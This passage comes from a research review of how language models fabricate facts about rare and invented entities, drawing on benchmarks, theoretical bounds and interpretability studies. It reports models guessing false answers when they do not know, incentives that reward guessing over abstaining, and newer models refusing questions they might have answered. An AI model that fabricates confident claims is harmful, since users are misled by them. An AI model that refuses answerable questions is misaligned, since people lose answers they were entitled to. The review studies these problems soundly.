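GPT-5.4 covered much less of the information in the sources about less popular entities, but its claims about them were nearly as reliable. With samples of 1,000, its differences in precision are not much larger than chance would produce. DeepSeek V3.2's claims did become less reliable for less popular entities, with precision 12 points higher in the top popularity band than in the other two. Llama 4 Scout recalled so little in every band that popularity made hardly any difference.

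GPT-5.4's flat line does not prove that rarity has no effect on fabrication, mainly because the benchmark excludes the rarest entities. Every entity must have at least ten Wikidata statements, so those in the lowest band, with 10 to 19, are obscure only compared with the rest. A language model also had to rate each entity as sufficiently informative, unambiguous and suitable for testing. Finally, the number of statements is a poor proxy for rarity, so each band probably mixes common and rare entities, which would flatten any real trend.

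The prompt also encourages shorter answers about obscure subjects by suggesting that there may be 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Some of the rise in recall may come from this instruction. Raising the suggested numbers from their lowest setting also reduced precision, from 78% to between 71% and 73% for GPT-5.4 and from 69% to between 49% and 55% for DeepSeek V3.2.

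Finally, low precision can overstate fabrication, because claims that the reference texts don't settle also lower it. In the main experiment, with 20 models, the judge found that the texts contradicted 11.5% of claims and did not settle another 24.2%. Unsettled claims are likely to be more common for entities with little written about them, which would make precision in the lowest band look worse than it is. If so, GPT-5.4's true precision may vary even less with popularity than the table suggests, at least within the range that BeQu covers.

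In the river descriptions that Braslavski and colleagues collected from GPT-5, however, the share of unsupported claims nearly doubled from the head to the tail. They reached further into the tail, ranked entities by page views, and checked claims against a single article, which is often short for an obscure river. They also asked for a description, which may push a model to fill a paragraph. Any of these differences could explain why their test shows a steep trend and the other shows almost none.

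Whether a model invents facts about a rare entity or stays silent may depend partly on the format of the test. BeQu offers one direct comparison, in which Giordano and Razniewski tested both an open request and a two-step prompt. The two-step prompt first asks the model which relations are relevant to an entity, then asks for each value separately and allows "don't know" as an answer. GPT-5.4's precision was 71% with the open request and 52% with the separate questions. The share of claims that the sources contradicted rose from 11% to 15%, and the rest of the drop in precision came from claims that the sources did not settle. Specific questions thus drew more doubtful answers from the same model, even though it could decline.

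The question format strongly affects how fabrication changes with rarity, but the model matters too. When a model must list a paper's authors, it fills nearly every gap in its knowledge with a false name. An open request lets it leave out what it does not know without anyone noticing. With an explicit "unsure" option, the outcome depends on the model, as the opposite trends of GPT-4 and Llama 2 show. Asking a chatbot who wrote a particular paper is closer to the authorship test, while asking for an introduction to a composer is closer to BeQu. People do both, so a single curve of fabrication against rarity would not describe both uses.

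### Some kinds of fact invite guesses

The *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li's benchmark of questions in seven tiers of obscurity, show large differences in error rates between kinds of fact. Models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47% of questions about founding years, apparently as a share of all responses, and to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Li's explanation is that any four-digit number looks plausible as a year, so a model that does not refuse to answer will easily produce one. This is probably part of the reason, but capitals are also among the best-known facts about a place, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the kind of fact from the effect of its rarity.

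The number of plausible answers also affects the measured fabrication rate. When there are only a few, a guess will often be right, and the test will count it as knowledge. A model is much more likely to guess the country of a court case written in English than the exact year a bridge opened. Two models with the same knowledge and the same tendency to guess would therefore have different fabrication rates if one were tested on countries and the other on years.

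A change in the mix of questions can distort a comparison between common and rare entities. In an early version of Li's benchmark, every Wikidata question in the two most obscure tiers asked for a founding year. Any increase in wrong answers in those tiers would have reflected the type of question as well as the obscurity of the entities. After an audit, Li replaced some questions, and the two tiers now include 16 kinds of fact, such as the mouths of rivers and the directors of films.

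A relation's rarity seems to matter less than an entity's. Sun and colleagues sorted their DBpedia questions by the number of statements that use each relation. GPT-4 fabricated more often on rarer relations than on common ones (26% of questions against 20%), but Llama 2 fabricated much less often (24% against 42%), and the other models showed no consistent pattern. Questions about a rare relation may still be easy, particularly if the database records that relation mainly for famous entities.

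### The effect of refusal policy

Models varied widely in how often they guessed when they did not know the answers to questions in Li's three most obscure tiers. Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer in 89 to 97% of these cases and refused in the rest. Anthropic's Claude models guessed in 11% on average, ranging from 3% to 28%. The largest contrast was within OpenAI, whose GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini guessed in 98 to 99% of cases, while its small GPT-5 models, nano and mini, guessed in 3 to 4%. Li attributes such differences to refusal policy, meaning how strongly a developer's later training teaches a model to decline when it is unsure.

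A model can fabricate less about rare entities than common ones, even though it knows less about them, if it guesses less often when asked about rare ones. Suppose three models each know 90 of 100 common facts and 20 of 100 rare ones, and all their guesses are wrong. The first guesses whenever it does not know, so its fabrications rise from 10 for common facts to 80 for rare ones. The second refuses whenever it does not know, so it fabricates nothing in either set. The third guesses at every common fact it does not know but at only one in ten of the rare facts it does not know, so it fabricates 10 times about common entities and 8 times about rare ones.

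Refusal also affects accuracy, since a cautious model may decline questions it could have answered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's benchmark, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth of the seven tiers, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. If Sonnet 4 knew at least as much as its predecessor, most of the drop comes from its greater caution. Li calls this explanation plausible but unproven, because nobody can grade an answer the model did not give.

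The same problem affects comparisons between more recent models. Claude Opus scored 73.5% in version 4.6, 67.6% in 4.7 and 61.9% in 4.8, while refusals became more common. Li's main score gives zero points for both refusals and wrong answers, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. With a mild penalty for wrong answers, the order of the Opus versions largely reverses. Someone who looked only at accuracy by tier could therefore mistake more refusals on obscure questions for less knowledge.

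Newer models can also answer more obscure questions. In Li's sixth tier, GPT-5 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 67.4%. In the seventh, even the best models answered only about 22 to 28% correctly, and Li warns that this includes some lucky guesses and a few questions too easy for the tier. A fixed set of "rare" entities will therefore become easier over time, even though rare facts in general remain difficult.

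The newest models also vary widely in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. On *AA-Omniscience*, Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed, while Claude Fable 5.2 guessed far more often than earlier Claude models did in Li's test, though the two tests used different questions and instructions. A model's developer and release date don't reliably predict how it will handle questions about rare entities.

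### Fabrications about popular subjects

Models fabricate facts about popular entities in a different way than about rare ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that completes a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with "Chicago". The answer is false, but it reflects a real connection, since many texts mention Obama and Chicago together. They contrast this with a sentence about the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person the model has no information about. If the model writes "Portland", her name has had almost no influence on the answer.

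To separate the two kinds, the researchers turned 12,293 Wikidata statements into unfinished sentences and had two open models complete them. For each false completion, they ran the model again while blocking the internal connections through which later words draw on the subject's name. They called the fabrication "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and many correct answers must also fall below it, so the share of each kind depends on where the threshold is set.

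The shares for Llama 3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, changed sharply with the subject's Wikipedia page views.

| Page views | Correct | Associated fabrications | Unassociated fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Fabrications fell from 95% of answers about obscure subjects to 48% of answers about better-known ones, while the associated kind grew from about 1% of fabrications to nearly 30%. As in the authorship study, the task offered no natural way to abstain, which partly explains the high rate for obscure subjects.

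A model can also answer a question about an obscure entity with facts about a better-known one. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, specifying that it was published in 1996. The recorded answer was the thriller writer Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, whose later novel of the same title is much more famous. A test that sorts entities by popularity would count this as an error about a rare book, although it probably came from the model's knowledge of the famous one.

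Cheang and colleagues trained the model separately to refuse each kind of fabrication while keeping its correct answers. It refused 82% of unassociated fabrications but only 33% of associated ones, because its internal activity when producing associated fabrications closely resembled its activity when it answered correctly. If larger models behave the same way, training them to decline will remove more fabrications about obscure subjects than about famous ones. This would help explain how a model such as GPT-4 could fabricate less often in the tail than in the head, despite knowing far less about the tail.

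## Why would a model fabricate more about rare facts?

A model fabricates when it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It may fail to give the right answer because the training text never stated the fact, because the model had no room to store it, or because the model stored it but cannot recall it. Some evidence supports each of these causes, and a statistical argument explains why a newly trained model would guess in such cases.

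### Facts that the training text never stated

The statistical argument is about arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a rule or pattern. Anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen them compared, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday. A model can learn a birthday only from a text that states it.

Suppose a training text mentions such facts 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of facts that appear only once. The missing mass is the chance that a new mention from the same source will be of a fact that is not in the text. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance, which originated with Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953, is the share of mentions whose fact appears exactly once. Here that is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

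If we remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain the same fact, because 200 of the mentions state facts that appear only once. Checking a new mention against the whole text is nearly the same test, so about 20% of new mentions should state facts that the text lacks.

The estimate divides the number of facts that appear once by the total number of mentions, not by the number of distinct facts. If the other 800 mentions cover only 100 facts, then two-thirds of the facts in the text appear once, but the missing mass is still about 20%. The same reasoning can help estimate how complete a catalogue is.

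### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this estimate to prove a lower bound on how often a model fabricates. The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is true, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. The bound is strongest for a calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Likewise, when a calibrated model gives statements a certain probability, their average frequency in the source of its training text matches that probability.

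In the example above, 80% of new statements from the source repeat facts in the training text, and 20% state facts that are not in it. A model that only repeated its training text would give those known facts 100% of its probability, 20 points too much. A calibrated model has to give about 20% to statements that are not in its training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones because each person has only one birthday, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

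The simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

fabrication rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false statements) − 7/√n

The fabrication rate is the share of the model's statements that are fabricated. The share seen once is the Good-Turing estimate, and n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones. Suppose the share seen once is 20%, miscalibration is 5%, there are a million false statements for each true one, and the model trained on a million documents. The minimum fabrication rate is then 20 − 5 − 0.03 − 0.7, or about 14%.

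The bound applies separately to each kind of fact. In Kalai and Vempala's example, if half of all posts about who ate what for lunch state something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about lunch. They saw no statistical need for models to invent references to scientific papers, because even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. They suggested limited storage as another possible cause of invented references.

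In the authorship study, however, models almost never identified who wrote rarely cited papers. Zhong and colleagues searched the corpus, but their results depended too much on formatting to show whether these papers were missing from the training text or the models had failed to retain them.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

People usually ask a model specific questions, and it can decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to this case. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, so the model can't infer it from the rest of the text. Each training example pairs a question with either its right answer or "I don't know".

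A singleton is a question that the training examples answer exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers falsely. E is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term accounts for random variation in the training sample. It is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is only informative when the training sample is very large. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model would answer at least 19% of birthday questions falsely.

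The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives an answer to which it assigns a probability above 1/E and how often such answers occur in the source of the training examples.

The proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Kalai and colleagues showed that any model that writes answers can also be used to judge them, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. They then proved that its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging, apart from small corrections and δ. If a birthday is not in the model's training data, its judgments will be wrong half the time. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, so the model will nearly always write a false date if it answers.

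They also proved that a calibrated model can have an error rate only slightly above the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

The bound uses singletons, the facts that appear once in the training text, only to estimate how many facts are missing from that text. A model could remember every singleton and still fabricate at the minimum rate, because its errors would come from questions that the training text never answered. The bound is also an average over questions as common as those in the training text. A test that draws entities evenly from Wikidata includes a much larger proportion of obscure ones, so the share of missing facts could be much higher, and the fabrication rate with it.

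### How realistic are the assumptions?

Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a base model, which has only gone through the first stage of training, on a large collection of text. This training scores the model on how much probability it gives to the text it sees. If δ were well above zero, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve the score, so training tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before the later stage of training and less well calibrated after it.

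Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship between facts seen once, calibration and fabrication in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained bigram models on records listing a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. A bigram model chooses each item based only on the one before it. As the share of records seen once rose from 0 to 100%, fabrications rose from about 0 to about 50% of generated records. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with fabrication rising only half as fast as the share seen once.

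They then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut fabrications by about 40%, although the share of facts seen only once stayed the same. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it wrote those more often and guessed at others less often. Its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training kept improving accuracy, so the repetition would be little help to someone asking about an obscure person. In the two GPT-2 models, repetition at the end increased fabrication, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%, so the method may not work on the much larger models that people use.

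It is harder to defend the assumption that every kind of fact is arbitrary. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model would almost never state a true fact it had not seen, so it could discover almost nothing. They assume instead that some unseen statements have a substantial chance of being true. If each of these statements has a 50% chance of being true, a model that writes them should produce one discovery for every fabrication.

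They tested this idea by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and DNA sequence changes with given effects, then checking the output against results that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training data contained more facts seen only once made more correct predictions. The gaps in the data that lead to fabrication can therefore also lead to true new statements, if the subject has enough structure to guide a guess.

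Some catalogue facts are more arbitrary than others. The year a bridge opened is close to arbitrary, but a river's country can often be guessed from its name. The bound should therefore describe questions about years and birthdays better than questions about countries.

### Abstention and the reward for guessing

A model that declined every question it could not answer would fabricate nothing, but its answers would no longer resemble the training text, where "I don't know" is less common. By the inequality above, its miscalibration δ would be at least the singleton rate minus the small corrections. It would still be more useful than a model that guesses.

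The bound therefore shows that fabrication is hard to avoid in base models, which are trained to imitate text. OpenAI states in its summary of the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits what it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026)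 later made the same case in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the threshold is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with 80% confidence would then have an expected score of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2, or −1 point, so the model should abstain. The net score of AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

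This incentive is strongest for rare facts, because models most often have to choose between guessing and declining when asked about them. It is a plausible reason why models still guess after years of work on the problem, but the argument does not show how much of their guessing comes from such tests. Developers can overcome the incentive, since some current models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, rarely guess.

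### Does a model have to be calibrated to fabricate?

Das and Srivastava (2026) ask in *Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination* whether a model could avoid fabrication by being miscalibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training text. If that text contains only true statements, every fabrication must be an innovation. They also prove that nearly every new statement a model writes is false if the model cannot tell true from false among the statements it has not seen, and true ones are very rare among them.

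Suppose there are a million unseen statements for every one that is true. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, false statements receive at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements. Concentrating that probability on a few statements doesn't help, because the model cannot identify the true ones. Spreading it over many doesn't help either, because almost all of them are false. More training text also makes no difference as long as the model continues to produce new statements.

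A model can therefore fabricate without being calibrated, but calibration helps predict how much it will fabricate. Das and Srivastava also link innovation to missing mass, but their bound divides the missing mass by roughly the number of true facts. With a million true facts, a missing mass of 20% would guarantee an innovation rate of only 0.00002%, even in a calibrated model. Kalai and Vempala's bound is much more informative when its stronger assumptions hold.

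The result also relies on a narrow definition of truth, in effect the closed-world assumption. If a model is trained on a sample of Wikipedia, anything it writes that is not in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The other main premise is that a model cannot tell which unseen statements are more likely. Experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that this premise fails in some sciences.

Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share judged unlike a review closely followed the innovation rate. The experiment does not settle why a model would fabricate more about rare facts, because it measures whether a text makes sense as a review, not whether it states a fact correctly. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's output might let it say new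 things with fewer errors.

### Limited room for facts

The bounds cannot explain why models also fail on facts stated in their training text. In the study by Kandpal and colleagues, for example, BLOOM missed most questions that had about 10 relevant documents, although some of those documents probably contained the answer. One possible reason is that the model lacked the capacity to store the answers.

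A language model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites two estimates of how much factual information each parameter can hold: about 2 bits, from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, and about 3.6 bits, from Morris and colleagues. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Finding an organisation's founding year among about 500 possible years takes about nine such questions, so the year takes up about 9 bits.

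At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 220 to 440 million founding years if it stored nothing else, not even which organisation each year belongs to. Real models also have to store grammar, vocabulary and ways of solving problems. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

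Li expects models to miss the rarest facts because they have room for only some of the facts in their training data. Common facts appear many times during training, so a model memorises facts down to some frequency and misses most of the rarer ones. A larger model can memorise rarer facts. Because the frequencies of facts are so uneven, each tenfold increase in size should raise accuracy by roughly the same number of points. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy on Li's benchmark.

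This fit may partly reflect how Li filtered the questions, which favoured ones that larger models answer better. But Kandpal and colleagues had already found a similar pattern with ordinary trivia questions. Li reports that the logarithm of model size explained 98% of the variation within the BLOOM family.

Two other results support the idea that storage matters. The first concerns mixtures of experts, which are models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. Their total number of parameters predicted accuracy on Li's questions better than the number used for each word, as one would expect if the limit is storage. The second is that newer open models recalled hardly any more facts than older ones of the same size. The difference was about 0.1 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the general trend towards more capable small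 models would have predicted 1.3 points. Developers seem to have learned to fit more skill, but not more facts, into the same number of parameters.

Limited room to store facts explains why a model would lack a rare one, but not why it would give a false answer instead of declining to answer. A false answer becomes more likely when the model has stored enough to recognise a subject but too little to describe it. Li gives the example of Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

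### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

A model may also store a fact and fail to produce it. In the study by Nishida and colleagues, Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's profession when prompted with his usual name but not with his pseudonym. In BeQu, Claude Opus 4.6 listed many more correct facts when it reasoned for longer. In both cases, the model must have stored at least some of the facts it failed to give.

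Zhong and colleagues used a multiple-choice test to find out whether this also explains the false author lists. For each of their 9,108 papers, they gave GPT-4o the title, the year and four author lists of equal length, one real and three false. They made the false lists by drawing names at random from other papers in the same field.

GPT-4o picked the right author list for about 84% of papers with at most two citations. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so Zhong and colleagues rescaled the results to make guessing score 0 and a perfect record score 100%, which gives GPT-4o a corrected score of 79%. When it had to name the same papers' authors itself, its average score was below 1%. Of all the papers on which it did badly at naming authors, it recognised the right list for 94%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it failed mainly because it could not retrieve what it knew.

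However, a model could often rule out the false lists without having learned who wrote the paper. Co-authors tend to work on the same topic, often in the same country, while a random list from medicine might combine a heart surgeon in Japan with an epidemiologist in Brazil. The model could choose the list that looks most like a real team, or the one with a name that suits the title.

Zhong and colleagues therefore ran two harder versions. In one, each false list was the real list with one author replaced by someone from the same field. In the other, the first author stayed in place and the replacement was one of the first author's real collaborators. For papers with a single author, the false options were three of that person's collaborators. The table shows the corrected scores for three of the citation bands.

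| Citations | Random names | One name from the same field | One real collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 79% | 78% | 53% |
| 33–64 | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 4,097 or more | 100% | 93% | 95% |

Replacing one name with another from the same field made almost no difference for the rarest papers, but the options in this version may themselves reveal the answer. Suppose the real authors are A, B and C, and the four options are ABC, XBC, AYC and ABZ. Each real name appears in three of the four options, so a model can find the real list by choosing the most common name in each position, even if it has no information about these people. This works unless all three false lists replace the same author.

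The version with real collaborators is the most convincing. GPT-4o's corrected score of 53% for the rarest papers means it answered about 65% of the questions correctly, far above the 25% expected by chance. The most-common-name trick could inflate this score too, but only for papers with at least three authors, because the first author never changes. A control that showed the four lists without the title would measure how often GPT-4o can pick the real one from the names alone.

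Even if GPT-4o does recognize the right answer, it may not have stored the full list of authors. Choosing one of four options takes at most 2 bits of information, while naming several people takes far more. A weak association between a title and one surname might be enough to choose correctly but not to write the list. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o has often stored something about who wrote an obscure paper, but weaker evidence that it has stored the complete list and can't retrieve it.

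### What a model's internal state reveals

Zhong and colleagues also looked for signs of a paper's rarity inside two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They recorded each model's internal activity at the end of the question, before it started writing the answer. They then fitted a linear formula to predict each paper's citation count from this activity, and tested it on papers left out of the fitting.

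The formula explained about 62% of the variation in the logarithm of citations for Qwen and 59% for Mistral. A formula based on the title's wording explained only 13%, so the models were not just recognising popular topics. After the researchers removed what the title could explain, the internal activity still explained about half of the remaining variation. The models therefore seem to register how well known a paper is before they name its authors.

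The models named authors somewhat more accurately for papers that looked better known by this measure. Qwen's average error fell from 99% in the lowest tenth of papers to 84% in the highest, and Mistral's fell from nearly 100% to 88%.

To test whether this internal signal affects the answers, the researchers changed it. They compared each model's average internal activity for correct and false answers, then pushed the model away from the pattern for correct ones. On 50 papers per model that the model normally got right, Qwen's error rose from 10% to 70% and Mistral's from 36% to 82%. Random changes of the same size raised Qwen's error to 30–48% and Mistral's to 48–52%, so only part of the increase comes from this particular signal.

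Pushing the models towards the pattern for correct answers did not help them name authors they had missed. If the models had fully stored the names and only this signal had been too weak, the push might have helped somewhat. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the signal causes the errors, and the samples are small.

The results may be more useful for explaining abstention. If a model detects that a subject is obscure before it answers, it could use that information to decline. This may be why GPT-4 abstained more often on rare entities in the study by Sun and colleagues. The prompt in the authorship study did not allow abstention.

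### Popular facts that displace rarer ones

A model may also get a rare fact wrong because a more popular one interferes, which researchers call knowledge overshadowing. This is probably why GPT-4 credited Stuart Woods's *Choke* to Chuck Palahniuk. Li cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which popular knowledge suppressed less popular knowledge, and the hallucination rate rose with the logarithm of popularity.

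In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mechanism. They treat an answer as the result of a competition between associations learned in training. If the question does little to favour one of them, the association that was more common in the training text tends to win. For example, a model asked whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity may still choose Einstein, because so many texts link him to the theory.

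To test this, they wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. They put 2,925 such questions to GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, using eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. When the only options were the two names, the models chose the wrong scientist in between 2.5% and 37% of cases. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so it had failed to use facts it could recall.

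This is clearer evidence of unused knowledge than the authorship test, because the researchers checked the facts one by one. But the models only had to choose between two names in the question rather than recall a rare fact unaided, so the test does not directly measure overshadowing in the long tail.

Overshadowing probably accounts for only a small part of fabrication about the most obscure entities. It requires a link between the question's subject and the popular fact that replaces the right answer. Cheang and colleagues found signs of such a link in only about 1% of Llama 3's false answers about the least-viewed subjects. Overshadowing may matter more for entities that share a name with something famous, such as the lesser-known Colorado Rivers.

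## Can invented names stand in for rare real entities?

Every test described so far requires a correct answer to each question, and correct answers are hardest to find for the rarest entities. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking about things that don't exist. Any detail a model gives about an invented name is a fabrication, so testers don't need a list of true answers and can write as many questions as their budget allows.

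Bang and colleagues had another reason to invent names for *HalluLens*. They judge hallucination against training data, which they usually cannot see, but they can be fairly sure that no training text describes something they have just made up. One of their tests mixes parts of existing names for animals, plants and medicines, producing animals such as *Penapis lusitanica*. Another has language models invent events, products and businesses, such as the Storyhouse bookshop.

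However, the results of such tests apply to rare entities only if models treat invented names much like real names they have hardly ever seen. Two studies from 2026 compared these cases directly, and their results seem to conflict.

### Names made from real parts

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, assembled 62,411 invented names, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are entities such as festivals, elections and accidents. Their program makes terms by blending parts of real words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It makes entities by taking a word sequence that recurs in real names of the same kind, such as "Battle for", and adding a rarer word or phrase, such as "Wagner". Most of the real entity names came from Wikidata, which was used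 to build the questions but not to provide answers.

The researchers then searched for each name in a version of Dolma with 2.6 trillion tokens, trying four patterns of capitalisation. They dropped the 31,001 of 109,573 candidates that appeared at least once. They also removed some of the remaining entities so that no recurring sequence appeared in more than 20 names.

The main questions asked whether the thing exists, what it means, when it happened or emerged, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response abstained. Expressing doubt, asking for context or suggesting that the user meant something else counted as abstaining, and every other response counted as a fabrication. The table shows fabrications as a share of all questions for six small open models, averaged over 17 categories of names.

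| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 14% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 14% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 25% | 13% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% | 24% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

On average, models fabricated half as often when asked whether the thing exists as when asked what the name means. Questions about meaning, date and place all imply that the thing exists. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and added that people also call it the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

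The fabrication rate for questions about meaning may be somewhat too high, because many of the invented terms consist of meaningful words. Anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug can guess that "levamisole dermatitis" is a skin inflammation it causes. If a model states this as fact, the answer counts as a fabrication, even though it is a sensible reading of the term. The same answer counts as an abstention if the model presents it as a guess. Questions about dates and places don't have this problem.

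Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. On a subset of 2,260 names, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave false answers about whether 6% of terms and 9% of entities existed, but explained the meaning of 42% of terms and 31% of entities. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gave locations for 16% of invented entities, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so for 43%. Specialist training had mixed effects. SaulLM, a legal model, fabricated answers to 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general Mistral model it is based on. MedGemma, a medical model, fabricated answers about invented medical terms in 47% of cases, compared with 90% for its general counterpart.

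A response that abstains can still contain fabrications about something else. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false claims in 11 of them. For example, one response from Qwen 3 8B expressed doubt that the Delta Air train crash had happened, but then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

### Counting names, claims and professed knowledge

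In BeQu, Giordano and Razniewski used only 100 non-existent entities, which they wrote by hand. Some are plausible, such as the Valdora Strait, and others absurd, such as the Milan Flying Public Transport System. They kept the benchmark's usual open request, so the right response was an empty list.

| Model | Invented entities described, of 100 | Claims made | Claims per entity described |
|---|---|---|---|
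| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | about 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | about 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | about 7 |

Llama 4 Scout described the most non-existent entities, but DeepSeek V3.2 made three times as many claims about them. Which model looks worse therefore depends on whether the tester counts the entities described or the claims made.

An even simpler measure is to ask models how much they know. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues had 57 models rate their own knowledge of 200 invented microbes. The names fell into four groups of fifty: combinations of ordinary English words ("Blue Apple"), combinations of Latin words, real genera with invented species names (*Escherichia phantasmus*), and invented genera with real species names (*Pseudobacterium coli*). The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5%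 of cases, and the worst in about 65%.

If claims of "limited" knowledge also count, the range becomes 0.5% to 92%. But one of the three prompts gave models no way to say that they knew nothing, so "limited" was the most honest answer available. A model might also reasonably claim limited knowledge of *Escherichia phantasmus* because it knows about the genus. These ratings show how readily a model claims knowledge, which may differ from how often it would invent details if asked for them.

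### Comparing invented names with rare ones

To test whether models treat rare entities like invented ones, Jung and Gonen collected about 2,200 real names that appear at most 15 times in Dolma and about 2,000 that appear at least 500 times. They put the four kinds of question to eight models: the six in the first table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OLMo-7B, which was trained on this version of Dolma.

The abstention rate for invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare names, but only 0.31 with the rate for common names. Both correlations were calculated across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two kinds of name (terms and entities).

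The models also abstained in similar ways for rare and invented names. Gemini sorted the abstentions into five types, such as expressing uncertainty, suggesting another name, or declining to give a date while treating the thing as real. For a typical model, 9% of the abstentions on rare names would have to change type to match the mix for invented names. For common names, the figure was 43%, largely because models more often treated the thing as real. The sorting is only moderately reliable, but Gemini agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

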